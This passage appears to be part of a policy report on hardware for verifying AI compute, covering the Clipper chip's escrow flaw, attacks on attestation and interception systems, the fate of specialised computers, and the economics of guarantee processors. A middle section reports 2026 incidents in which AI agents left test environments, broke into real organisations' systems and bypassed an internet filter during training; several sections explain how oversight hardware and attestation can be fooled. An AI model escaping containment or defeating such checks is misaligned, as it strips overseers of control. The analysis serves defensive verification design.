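The NSA kept the cipher secret and had the chip made to resist tampering, partly so that nobody could use the cipher without the access field. Five outside cryptographers reviewed the cipher in 1993 and found no weakness in it. The important flaw was somewhere else. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype encryption card that used the same scheme and published the result in 1994 as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a meaningless access field will pass about once in every 65,536 attempts. At about 38 milliseconds an attempt:

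65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

After that wait, a user could have a conversation protected by the government's cipher, with an access field that was useless to police. The chip's tamper resistance did not prevent this because Blaze never opened the chip or broke the cipher.

The NSA didn't dispute the finding, but one of its officials replied that people who wanted to avoid surveillance would probably choose simpler methods. This was reasonable for telephone calls, since few callers would wait 42 minutes, but less so for stored files or email. In 1995 Yair Frankel and Moti Yung described another weakness, which let a user attach one device's access field to another device's messages.

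Nobody could correct the chips already made, because the checksum and the rule for checking it were built into the chip. The chip had no way to accept new instructions, and its tamper resistance blocked repairs as well as attacks. A longer checksum would also have needed a new message format that the old chips didn't recognise. The government would have had to replace every unit, or let new chips accept the old format and keep the flaw.

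The government had abandoned Clipper by 1996. The flaw embarrassed it, but weak sales and objections from companies and civil-liberties groups probably did more to end the project. For AI oversight, Clipper shows the risk of fixing a whole protocol in silicon before outsiders have had a chance to attack it. Petrie's licence blocks are similarly permanent because their logic and public keys are wired in. His 128-bit random numbers are far too long to guess in this way, but a mistake elsewhere in the blocks could last as long as the chips.

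### Wrong configuration

Hardware protection works only if it is switched on correctly. Attestation is supposed to show whether it was, but this check can fail. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, in which a malicious host stopped AMD's protection from starting properly. The host could then read and change protected memory while giving the customer a valid attestation report, and the researchers said the attack worked every time. Mior had a similar result later that year, when a machine passed its start-up checks even though a critical protection was missing.

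AMD can correct the flaws that let such settings pass unnoticed. Most configuration mistakes don't involve a flaw in the chip at all.

In 2026, AI agents running on ordinary servers and networks left their test environments several times. OpenAI reported in August that a large group of its agents, which it was testing for hacking ability, had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models.

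Special hardware would probably not have prevented the Anthropic incidents, because the tests were set up wrongly. Guillotine's supervisor still passes on requests that seem reasonable, and people decide what counts as reasonable. If they had mistakenly approved a route to the real internet, a custom machine would have delivered the same traffic. For a test that needs no outside connection, staff can unplug the network cable from an ordinary server.

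The OpenAI incidents are harder to judge. A machine with no physical path to the internet would have stopped the agent that contacted the chatbot, but a purpose-built filter with the same gap in its rules would not have. Special hardware helps more when a model attacks the isolating software itself, as a highly capable hacking model might, because separate processor cores and memory give the model less to attack.

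Custom machines might have fewer settings to get wrong, and their designers could make "no connection" the default. But fewer engineers would know how to run them, and mistakes are more likely on unfamiliar equipment. On either kind of machine, an operator can usually correct a bad setting within minutes. Finding it takes longer, and some of Anthropic's mistakes went back about three months.

### Interception systems that intruders used

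Oversight equipment lets someone watch or stop other people's machines, and an intruder may want that power too. Intruders have already targeted the systems that telephone companies use to let police listen to calls.

In Greece, unknown intruders monitored more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network, including the prime minister's, from about the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstruct the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's telephone exchanges were specialised computers made by Ericsson, and a 2003 software upgrade had included functions for lawful interception. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate management system that would normally handle police requests and record each tap. The intruders installed hidden software that used the interception functions directly and copied calls to prepaid phones.

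The exchanges ran unusual software that few people understood, but this didn't keep the intruders out. It may even have helped them remain unnoticed. Engineers discovered the intruders' software only after it had interfered with the delivery of text messages. Vodafone quickly removed it, which made it harder for investigators to find out who was responsible.

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build in a means of interception. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had entered the networks of several large American carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests and had obtained private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government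 and politics.

Both cases involved equipment and functions that existed for lawful oversight, and neither required anyone to break a cipher or open a chip. A guarantee processor would be a similar target. If intruders could change its rules, they might copy a developer's data or shut down a rival country's data centres. Requiring several governments to sign the rules would help against a corrupt official, but less against intruders who ran their own code inside the device, as intruders did in the Greek exchanges.

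The same danger exists for oversight software, but the harm depends on what the software can do. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't disable a GPU, so someone who took it over could use it to get information about the machines but not to stop them.

### One flaw in every unit

A flaw in a commodity processor can affect many machines. StackWarp affected AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth, and Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all commercially available server products of this kind. Buying from several makers would normally limit the damage, but DDRop worked against both Intel and AMD. The two companies designed their processors separately, but both left out the freshness guarantee so that they could protect large amounts of memory.

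This is a problem for designs that rely on variety, such as flexHEG's option of three guarantee processors or Petrie's mixture of security blocks. Variety protects against one company's mistake or back door, but less well against a trade-off that every designer makes because they all face the same limits on cost, heat or speed.

One advantage of a custom device is that there would be fewer units to replace. But if an agreement between states required the same device on every large accelerator, a single flaw could undermine everyone's evidence at once. Ordinary servers can also fail together, but an inspector who has never relied on a single chip has other records to check.

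Ansari thinks governments pose a more serious threat through sabotage during production than through attacks on finished chips. Opening and editing chips one at a time takes specialised laboratories, and doing it to thousands would be implausibly expensive even for a state. A back door inserted in the design, at the factory or during packaging appears in a whole production run, and inspectors would struggle to detect it in either kind of hardware. A custom oversight chip is simpler to examine, but a saboteur would know exactly what it was for, whereas someone altering general-purpose processors can't be sure where each one will end up.

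### What supporters of special hardware reply

Supporters of custom hardware know this history. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem. Supporters argue that the worst failures came from closed designs, chips nobody could update, and products whose makers never promised protection against tampering by the owner.

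The evidence for open designs is fairly good. Shen and Qin recount that AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023 and a researcher then found several flaws, including typing errors and missing input checks. A joint review by AMD and Google had found others before the product's first release. AMD published nothing on how its chips protected the root secret, so Shen and Qin had to take that system apart to find its weakness. The designers of flexHEG recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust that outsiders can already study. Attackers can study them too, so a long period of public testing before manufacture matters more for a chip than for a program.

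Authorised updates would address the Clipper problem. A guarantee processor runs software, so its owners and the approved governments could correct most mistakes in its rules. However, the first code it runs has to be permanent, or an attacker could replace it, and Milan's permanent boot code contained a flaw. Engineers can reduce the risk by making that code very short and testing it heavily. Fixed circuits can't be updated either. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, as Ansari reports, the owner has to replace a chip if researchers break a cipher built into its circuits.

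FlexHEG would use expiring licences to make owners install new rules. Commercial attestation has a weaker version of this, in which a customer can refuse to deal with a machine that reports old firmware. This works only if the report is accurate, and an owner with Milan's root secret could falsely claim to have installed every update.

The remaining reply is that verification needs less protection than critics suppose. Ansari divides attackers into three groups and argues for a different standard for each:

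| Attacker | Likely method | Standard Ansari proposes |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Changing firmware or disguising its work | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| A well-funded group outside government | Selective physical attacks with commercial tools | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| A state | Specialised laboratories or sabotage during production | Make sure that cheating leaves evidence |

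Tamper evidence would help against many of the attacks recorded in 2025 and 2026. Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all require someone to attach a device inside the server, and a sealed enclosure with cameras around it would make that difficult to hide across a whole data centre. An inspectorate could put such enclosures around ordinary servers without waiting for new chips.

Sakurai's proposal could support this. An organisation records the identity of each processor it looks after and signs a certificate for it. Anyone checking an attestation report also checks the certificate. A prototype added about five milliseconds and needed no change to the hardware. Sakurai has cloud providers and similar organisations in mind, and assumes attackers can't reach the machines those organisations control. That assumption fails if a developer vouches for its own data centre. An international inspectorate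 might instead issue the certificates after sealing each server, and cancel them if it found a broken seal.

Tamper evidence doesn't help against attacks that use only software. Fabricked, Mior and the attack on Milan can succeed without anyone touching the machine, so an inspector would find the seal intact and the report valid. A guarantee processor would be exposed to the same kind of attack, because its data, licences and updates would arrive through equipment that the owner controls. To catch a forged report, an inspector would need evidence from outside the device, such as power readings, network records or a rerun of part of the work on a separate machine.

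## What became of earlier specialised computers

An oversight device can fail even if nobody attacks it. Its maker may go bankrupt, or data centres may replace the accelerators it fits. No guarantee processor has reached the market, so there is no record of how long one would last, but companies and governments have built other specialised computers for decades. Several famous ones from the 1980s were gone by the mid-1990s, while graphics chips, which also began as specialised hardware, became standard equipment at AI companies.

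### Lisp machines

Lisp is a programming language that AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s. It suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write out facts and rules and the computer reasons from them, but it ran slowly on ordinary computers. A Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to check the type of each item before using it. On a conventional processor, these checks could make a simple addition take five times as long. Lisp programs also create and discard a lot of data, so the computer has to keep finding and reclaiming unused memory, which is called garbage collection.

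In the early 1970s, Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began designing a computer for Lisp. Each item of data carried a few extra bits that recorded its type. The processor checked the types while it did an addition, and discarded the result if the check failed. Later models also had hardware that helped with garbage collection. Programs also took up less memory. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues on the leading manufacturer of Lisp machines, cites a comparison from Knight's 1979 thesis. A short program for calculating factorials needed 160 bits on his machine and 576 on the PDP-10, the usual alternative.

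Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc., Xerox and Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines, at early prices of roughly $50,000 to $150,000. By 1988 there were perhaps 7,000 in total. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company later filed for bankruptcy.

Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, explains the company's failure in a blog post archived with *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Companies such as Sun began selling general-purpose workstations, and programmers found ways to run Lisp on them that were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes." The workstation makers could use processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM, which were getting faster and cheaper. Symbolics designed its own processors and sold too few machines to afford the newest manufacturing methods. For a while, Lisp machines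 still matched or beat the newest workstations on large Lisp programs, but they cost too much. Graylin and colleagues put the price at perhaps five times that of a machine from DEC, a large maker of general-purpose computers.

Symbolics also needed other companies to write applications for its machines. According to Weinreb, only one, ICAD, ever sold a major product that ran only on them. Software firms that chose special hardware had trouble selling their products. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program that ran only on a Xerox Lisp machine, and many potential buyers didn't want to install one. Neuron Data wrote similar software in C, a widely used language, and adapted it for Macintoshes, PCs and workstations. It eventually had more than 10,000 licensees.

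Besides competition, Weinreb blames poor management, expensive leases on buildings the company didn't need, and a collapse of interest in AI around 1988. He was writing from memory nearly 20 years after he left, according to lemonodor's blog post *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007), which quotes his account. Grants from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for many of the machines, and the agency cut its funding in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues put more weight on a lack of focus, since Symbolics designed its own monitors and email software as well as its chips. But LMI went bankrupt too, and Xerox and Texas Instruments stopped selling Lisp machines. Bad management alone is unlikely to explain why four companies with different managers failed in the same market.

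Symbolics tried to adapt by putting its processor on a card for the Macintosh, but Apple abandoned the type of slot the card needed. A later card used DEC's Alpha processor, which also disappeared. Makers of add-on safety devices would face the same risk, because a guarantee processor on a plug-in card needs a slot that the server's manufacturer can remove.

The software lasted longer than the hardware. Symbolics continued to sell its programming environment, and enthusiasts have written emulators, which imitate old Lisp machines on modern computers. An emulator would be much less useful for a guarantee processor. The emulator could reproduce the calculations, but the owner of the computer running it could change the rules or copy the key.

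### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. The computer would use logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules and the machine runs it by trying to prove a statement from them. Typical workstations could perform about 100,000 steps in such a proof each second. The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, by dividing the work among many processors.

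The project ran until 1994 and cost a little under ¥57 billion, about $320 million. It produced five working parallel computers, a database system, a program for legal reasoning and another for proving theorems. None of these led to commercial success. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that the project's workstations were often slower than those sold in shops.

The project's programming language, KL1, was also a problem. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, the computer tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere. KL1 instead committed to one rule and discarded the alternatives. This made it easier to divide the work among processors but removed much of what had made logic programming attractive for AI, so the engineers had in effect changed the task to suit the hardware.

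A committee set up by the ministry judged that the project had made major contributions to computing, although the committee had an obvious interest in saying so. The project trained a generation of researchers and advanced the theory of parallel programming. It also alarmed the governments of the United States, Britain and other European countries into starting their own programmes. But the project was small for an attempt to outpace ordinary computers. IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone, nearly five times what the Japanese project spent in total.

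### The Connection Machine

The Connection Machine was an American attempt to make computers faster through parallel processing. Danny Hillis developed the idea as a doctoral student at MIT and co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it. The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had only 4 kilobits of memory. All of them carried out the same instruction at once on different data. Each chip held 16 processors, and a network connected each of the 4,096 chips directly to 12 others.

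Hillis had AI in mind, but scientists turned out to be better customers. They needed fast arithmetic on numbers with many digits, and one-bit processors are slow at it. In 1987 Thinking Machines launched the CM-2, which added a numerical processor for every 32 one-bit processors, or 2,048 in a full machine. By 1990 the company had annual sales of $65 million and led the market for parallel supercomputers.

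In 1991 Thinking Machines replaced the one-bit processors in its earlier machines with SPARC chips, the commodity processors in Sun's workstations. The resulting CM-5 still had custom parts for fast arithmetic, and in 1993 a version with 1,024 processors was the fastest computer in the world. By then the company was losing money. DARPA and the US Department of Energy had cut their purchases in 1991 after critics accused them of favouring Thinking Machines over its competitors, and export rules prevented the company from selling its most powerful models abroad. It filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and Sun bought the hardware business.

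Commodity parts are not always enough to save a specialised product. They helped Thinking Machines build a faster computer, but they couldn't make up for the loss of two government customers. The company had sold at least 70 machines, a small base for a business that has to design a new supercomputer every few years. DARPA had taken its own Connection Machines out of service by 1996.

### The Cell processor

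Unlike the earlier machines, the Cell processor had millions of buyers. IBM, Sony and Toshiba designed it, and Sony put it in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. It combined one conventional processor core with eight simpler ones for fast arithmetic. To get the full speed, programmers had to divide their work among the simpler cores and write code to move data in and out of each one's small private memory.

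Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, say that the partners discontinued the Cell line after three years, partly because it was so difficult to program. The partners did give up hope early of developing Cell into a wider family of processors, but Sony sold the Cell-based PlayStation 3 for years afterwards.

A games studio could justify the extra work because a successful game might sell millions of copies on identical consoles. A bank or research laboratory would have had to rewrite its programs for a chip with an uncertain future. Cell therefore did reasonably well in consoles but badly as a general replacement for other processors. ClearSpeed, which also made highly parallel chips, had no console sales to support it and had to shrink after three years of low sales.

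### Graphics chips

To draw a picture on a screen, a computer does similar calculations for a very large number of points, and a GPU does many of them at once. One GPU that Thompson and Spanuth use as an example could do 3,584 in parallel, compared with 28 for an Intel server processor, although each step took about three times as long on the GPU.

People who played games and worked with graphics paid for the development of graphics processors (GPUs) long before it mattered to AI. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Each multiplication consists of many small, independent calculations, which a GPU can do at the same time. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best program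 the year before. AlexNet ran on GPUs, as did every later winner up to the time Thompson and Spanuth were writing.

GPUs were difficult to program too. Almost every personal computer contained one, but for years only the most determined programmers used them for anything other than graphics. Special programming tools, particularly Nvidia's CUDA, then made GPUs practical for fields such as finance and weather modelling. Sales to gamers had already paid for the chips, so Nvidia could wait for those other users. Thinking Machines had no comparable income while scientists learned its special languages.

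### Google's TPU

The TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) shows that a specialised chip can succeed without a mass market if one customer is large enough. In 2013, Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data-centre capacity to run the neural networks. Instead of buying more ordinary processors or GPUs, it designed a chip that ran only neural networks.

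Outside experts estimated the fixed cost of designing Google's chip at tens of millions of dollars. Google said the performance gain was equivalent to about seven years of Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double roughly every two years. It also said it saved more on data centres than it spent on the chip. Both claims are Google's own, but they are supported by its release in 2017 of a second version that could also train networks quickly.

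Google avoided several of the problems that troubled Symbolics. It didn't have to persuade outside customers to buy the chip. It knew which programs the chip would run, because it had written them, and its own engineers could adapt the software. If the design had disappointed, Google would have lost some money and bought GPUs instead.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Four things might explain why these computers survived or disappeared:

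| Computer | Who paid | Ordinary processors at the time | New software | The task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines | Researchers, often with government grants, and some companies | Improving fast | Few outside firms would write it | Lost popularity in the late 1980s |
| Fifth Generation | One Japanese ministry | Improving fast | A new language | Logic programming never became the main approach to AI |
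| Connection Machine | Mostly government agencies and scientists | Improving fast | Special languages for each model | Moved from AI to science |
| Cell | Console buyers | Slowing down | Games studios wrote it, but few others did | Stable for games |
| GPUs | Gamers, then AI companies | Improving fast, then slowly | Difficult until better tools arrived | Graphics, then matrix multiplication, both stable |
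| TPU | Google | Improving slowly | Google wrote it | Stable |

A paying mass market helps a specialised computer last, but it doesn't fully explain which ones did. Cell had a mass market and never spread far beyond the console, while the first TPU had a single customer. GPUs and the TPU both had enough demand to pay for the next version. The Connection Machine lost that demand when two agencies changed their buying policy.

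Governments might create demand for guarantee processors by requiring one on every large accelerator. This demand would be less exposed to research budget cuts than DARPA's purchases were, because chip buyers would pay for the processors. It would still depend on politics, because most owners would stop buying them as soon as the law allowed. Google, by contrast, continued with the TPU because the chip saved it money.

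The rate at which ordinary processors improved explains more. According to Thompson and Spanuth, their performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008. At the faster rate, an ordinary processor would catch up with a chip five times as fast in about four years. At 10% a year, it would take about 17. This simple break-even calculation omits the cost of designing the chip, which should also be included.

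Thompson and Spanuth see the same effect in electric motors. In the 1910s, a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach sold a universal motor for $11.50 that could drive several household appliances. Universal motors didn't improve as quickly as microprocessors later did, and manufacturers now put a different motor in each appliance. If universal motors had improved that quickly, people might still be moving one motor between appliances.

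Even so, slow improvement in ordinary processors was neither necessary nor sufficient for specialised hardware to succeed. GPUs sold well while ordinary processors were improving fastest, partly because gamers kept wanting better graphics and GPUs kept improving too. The Cell processor came out as progress in ordinary processors was slowing, but it still didn't become widely used.

All six computers needed new software, but they differed in who was willing to write it. Games studios did it for Cell because they expected to sell games, and Google did it for the TPU because it was also the user. Symbolics and Thinking Machines wrote a lot of software themselves but couldn't attract enough outside developers. Custom safety hardware may have an even harder time getting software written, because adapting software to a guarantee processor gives an accelerator's owner no extra speed and may let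 a regulator see more of what the owner does. Governments would probably have to pay for the work or require it, as they would the hardware.

Specialised hardware also does better when its task is stable. Graphics and matrix multiplication have needed much the same arithmetic for decades. Logic programming and Lisp-based expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules) lost favour while companies were still selling hardware for them. Cell also had a stable task, but that wasn't enough to bring it users outside games.

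Lasting demand, combined with somebody who has a reason to write the software, best fits the pattern of success and failure in the six cases. Both successes had these, and none of the failures had both outside a narrow niche. The pattern may not hold generally, because with six cases and four possible explanations it is easy to find some combination that fits.

### The hardware lottery

These histories cover whether a computer survived, while *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) covers what happens to the ideas that need it. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

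Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept that networks with many layers were promising. Hooker thinks unsuitable hardware was a large part of the reason. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, and training a large network quickly used up the channel's capacity. The specialised AI computers of the time didn't help much either. By her account, the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation computers favoured logic programming and Lisp, which were poorly suited to neural networks.

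Fortunately for neural networks, the games industry then paid for a chip that multiplied matrices well. That advantage may now hold back other ideas. Hooker describes the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects and how parts relate to wholes better than standard networks. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its steps don't look like large matrix multiplications. A researcher comparing the two designs on a GPU might reject capsule networks before finding out how good they could be.

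Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to prove, since nobody can rerun the history of a field with different chips. Capsule networks may simply not be very good. Still, researchers will test a design less often if each test takes ten times as long, whatever the design's merits.

### Safety methods that run badly on current chips

Safety methods can also lose the "hardware lottery", meaning that they do badly because they don't suit the available hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are a plausible example. Part of their enormous running time comes from the mathematics and would remain on any chip, but part comes from running them on accelerators built for a different kind of arithmetic. AI models tolerate small rounding errors, so accelerators are designed to be very fast at low-precision calculations, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large numbers. A regulator who looked only at today's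 running times might give up on proofs too early.

The same problem could affect the design of models. Hooker discusses unstructured pruning, in which developers delete individual connections that seem unnecessary from a network. This can shrink a network a lot, but most chips in 2020 couldn't skip the scattered gaps, so the smaller network didn't run much faster. If researchers found that heavily pruned networks were also much easier to inspect for dangerous behaviour, a developer who used them would get the safety benefit but not the expected speedup, and competitors who ignored the method would have the faster models.

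Chipmakers had already begun to support some forms of pruning when Hooker was writing, because customers would pay for cheaper computing. A safety method that doesn't save anyone money could wait much longer for hardware support. Hooker reports that a new chip typically takes two or three years to develop, and that designing hardware for a particular use makes economic sense only if the use lasts more than three years. Few chipmakers would take that risk for an experimental safety method. Governments could pay for the first chips, but they can also choose the wrong method, as happened with the Fifth Generation project.

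### Safety hardware tied to one kind of model

A government could make the opposite mistake by building safety hardware for a model design that developers later abandon. How likely this is depends on what the hardware checks.

Petrie's licence blocks are the least exposed to changes in model design, because they don't examine the work. A guarantee processor is more exposed, since the parties could update its rules but not its fixed parts. If it had dedicated circuits for rechecking matrix multiplications and developers moved to models that relied on other operations, it might become too slow to check a useful sample. A custom chip for producing proofs could be the most exposed if its circuits suited the layers of one type of network.

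AI companies have spent enormous sums on accelerators that are good at matrix multiplication, so they have a strong reason to keep designing models that use it. The hardware lottery may therefore keep a safety chip relevant for longer than the pace of AI research suggests. But a chip that relied on finer details, such as the order of steps in one model design, could still become obsolete, because developers can change those details without buying new accelerators.

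Safety hardware could also influence which models people build. If a required guarantee processor checked familiar designs quickly and unfamiliar ones slowly, developers would have another reason to stay with the familiar ones. That would make inspection easier, but it would also hold back any safer new design. Programmable hardware reduces this risk but runs more slowly. One option Hooker mentions is the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, though she says even simple programs for it are painful to write.

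### How far these cases apply to safety hardware

Six cases are a small sample, and they are here because they are famous. Historians write more about spectacular failures and enormous successes than about specialised circuits that work reliably for 20 years. Smartphones contain many such circuits. Thompson and Spanuth found that general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of an iPhone's main chip, and that specialised circuits for tasks such as graphics filled most of the rest. Nobody has to buy these circuits separately or decide whether to install them. A safety function built into every accelerator would be more like them than like a Lisp machine, which somebody had to choose over a workstation.

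The famous specialised computers were also built for performance. When workstations became good enough at running Lisp, customers could switch to them and lose only a little speed. But a regulator that replaced a guarantee processor with a program on the owner's server would lose the processor's protection, however fast the server was. Improvements in ordinary processors are therefore a much greater threat to hardware needed for speed, such as a chip for producing proofs, than to hardware needed for security.

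Faster accelerators can still outpace protective hardware, and a company with as few customers as Symbolics would struggle to redesign the hardware for each new generation. But its customers might accept an old, slow device for longer than Symbolics' customers did, since buyers of safety and security equipment often care more about certification than speed.

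## Cost, delay and coverage of custom safety hardware

A chip costs the same to design whether its maker sells a thousand or a million, so a custom safety device with few buyers would be expensive. It would also take years to reach most data centres, because companies would keep buying accelerators without it while engineers developed it. For a device that went into most new accelerators, the delay would be a much bigger problem than the design cost.

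### When a specialised chip pays for itself

Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many units of a specialised chip must sell for it to be a better buy than general-purpose processors. They compared one specialised chip with a series of cheaper general-purpose chips, each faster than the last. The specialised chip is much faster at first, but its speed stays the same.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value they use |
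|---|---|---|
| S | Speed of the specialised chip divided by the speed of the first general chip | 2, 10 or 100 |
| λ | Yearly improvement in the performance per dollar of general chips | 48% or 8% |
| r | The same improvement as a continuous rate, ln(1 + λ) | 0.392 or 0.077 |
| m | Years a buyer keeps each general chip | 4 |
| F | Fixed design cost of the specialised chip | $30 million |
| k | Cost of making one chip of either kind, without its design | $50 |
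| N | Number of specialised chips made | To be found |
| T | Years of use after which the two choices have cost the same | Depends on N |

Suppose the first general chip does one unit of work a year. The specialised chip does S × T units in T years. The general chips improve all the time, so their speed after t years is e^(rt), and over T years they do (e^(rT) − 1)/r units in total. The specialised chip is the better buy if it does at least as much:

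S × T ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/r

Dividing both sides by T gives the break-even rule:

S ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

T depends on the prices. Thompson and Spanuth assume that fixed costs make up half the cost of a general chip, so each one costs 2k. A specialised chip costs k to make, plus its share of the design cost, F/N. If both kinds have the same markup, the price of one specialised chip would buy (k + F/N)/(2k) general chips, and each of those lasts m years:

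T = m × (k + F/N)/(2k) = (m/2)(1 + F/(kN))

For example, if the maker sells 167,000 specialised chips, design adds $180 to the cost of each, bringing it to $230, compared with $100 for a general chip. The same money would buy 2.3 general chips, which would last about 9.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, the specialised chip has to be about ten times as fast to break even.

| Speed advantage | Units needed at 48% a year | Units needed at 8% a year |
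|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The estimates for slow improvement are too optimistic. If only 27,000 units were made, each specialised chip would cost about $1,160, as much as 11.6 general chips, so its owner would have to use it for 46 years. Hardly anyone would keep a chip that long, so a real manufacturer would probably need to sell more units.

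The number of units needed rises in proportion to the design cost. The $30 million figure is for a chip made with older manufacturing technology. Thompson and Spanuth put the design cost of a leading-edge chip at about $80 million in 2018, which would raise the number of units needed from 167,000 to about 445,000. New software adds to the fixed cost too. At their figure of $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program would cost about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office about $500 million.

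### Paying for a guarantee

A guarantee processor doesn't make an accelerator faster, and would probably slow it down a little. The right-hand side of the break-even rule is always greater than one while general chips are improving, so a device with no speed advantage can't satisfy it at any volume. That result is correct for a buyer who only wants computing power, but the rule leaves out the value to a regulator of a check that the owner can't remove.

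The rule does apply to hardware that only makes safety work faster, such as a chip for producing zero-knowledge proofs. Such a chip would have to compete with AI accelerators. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. General processors improved that fast in the early 2000s, so a proof chip would face the harder version of the rule.

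For a guarantee processor, it makes more sense to start from the extra cost that buyers would accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate an increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with "high-level buy-in." If c is the acceptable increase and P is the price of an accelerator, the number of units needed to pay for the design is:

N = F ÷ (c × P)

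Suppose the design costs $100 million and an accelerator costs $30,000. A 1% price increase adds $300 a chip, so the maker has to sell about 333,000 chips to recover the design cost.

Some of these assumptions can be updated. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 or the similar H200 at $26,000. No one has published a design cost for a finished guarantee processor, but Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to develop a working system.

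| Acceptable extra cost | $100 million design, $30,000 accelerator | $100 million design, $26,000 accelerator | $10 million design, $26,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 333,000 units | 385,000 units | 38,000 units |
| 5% | 67,000 units | 77,000 units | 7,700 units |
| 20% | 17,000 units | 19,000 units | 1,900 units |

The figures in the $10 million column are probably too low, since $10 million would pay for research and development but might not cover preparing a chip for mass production. On the other hand, Petrie and Aarne may mean a percentage of the whole data centre's cost. Servers, networks and buildings add a lot to the cost of the chips, so 1% of the total would pay for more hardware per accelerator than 1% of the chips' price.

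The simple formula also leaves out the cost of making and fitting each device. If that cost is v, the formula becomes:

N = F ÷ (c × P − v)

At 1% of $26,000, the allowance is $260 per accelerator. If a device cost $200 to make and install, $60 per sale would be left towards the design cost, and the maker would need to sell about 1.7 million devices to recover it. If a device cost $260 or more, no number of sales would recover the design cost. A sealed enclosure with sensors, a battery and a means of destroying the chip could plausibly cost more than $260.

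Lost computing power also counts. Petrie and Aarne allow 3% of an H100's computing power for encrypting the fast links between accelerators, which is more than the typical allowance even before counting the price of the device. Higher sales reduce each chip's share of the design cost but don't recover this computing power.

### The penalty for falling behind

If a chipmaker delays an accelerator to finish a safety feature, the accelerator loses ground to its competitors. A chip that arrives L years late, in a market where performance per dollar grows at a yearly rate of g, offers this fraction of current performance for the same money:

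(1 + g)^(−L)

Epoch AI's estimate for g is 49%, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

| Years late | If g is 36% | If g is 49% | If g is 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| 4 | 29% | 20% | 13% |

A buyer who accepted a chip one year late would have to spend 49% more to get the same computing power. That is far above even the 20% that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might tolerate with strong political support. The same formula gives the longest delay that each allowance would cover:

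L = ln(1 + c) ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 49% a year, an allowance of 1% covers a delay of nine days, 5% covers about six weeks, and 20% covers five and a half months. Even a short delay to a whole accelerator could therefore cost its buyers more than the safety device itself.

Actual progress is less smooth. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. A chip that arrived a year late in the first period would have been only slightly behind on this measure. In 2025, a buyer who could get only the previous year's mix of chips would have got about half as much performance per dollar. A chipmaker with an unfinished safety feature would probably leave it out and try again in the next generation. The accelerators would then arrive on time, but one more generation would have no safety hardware.

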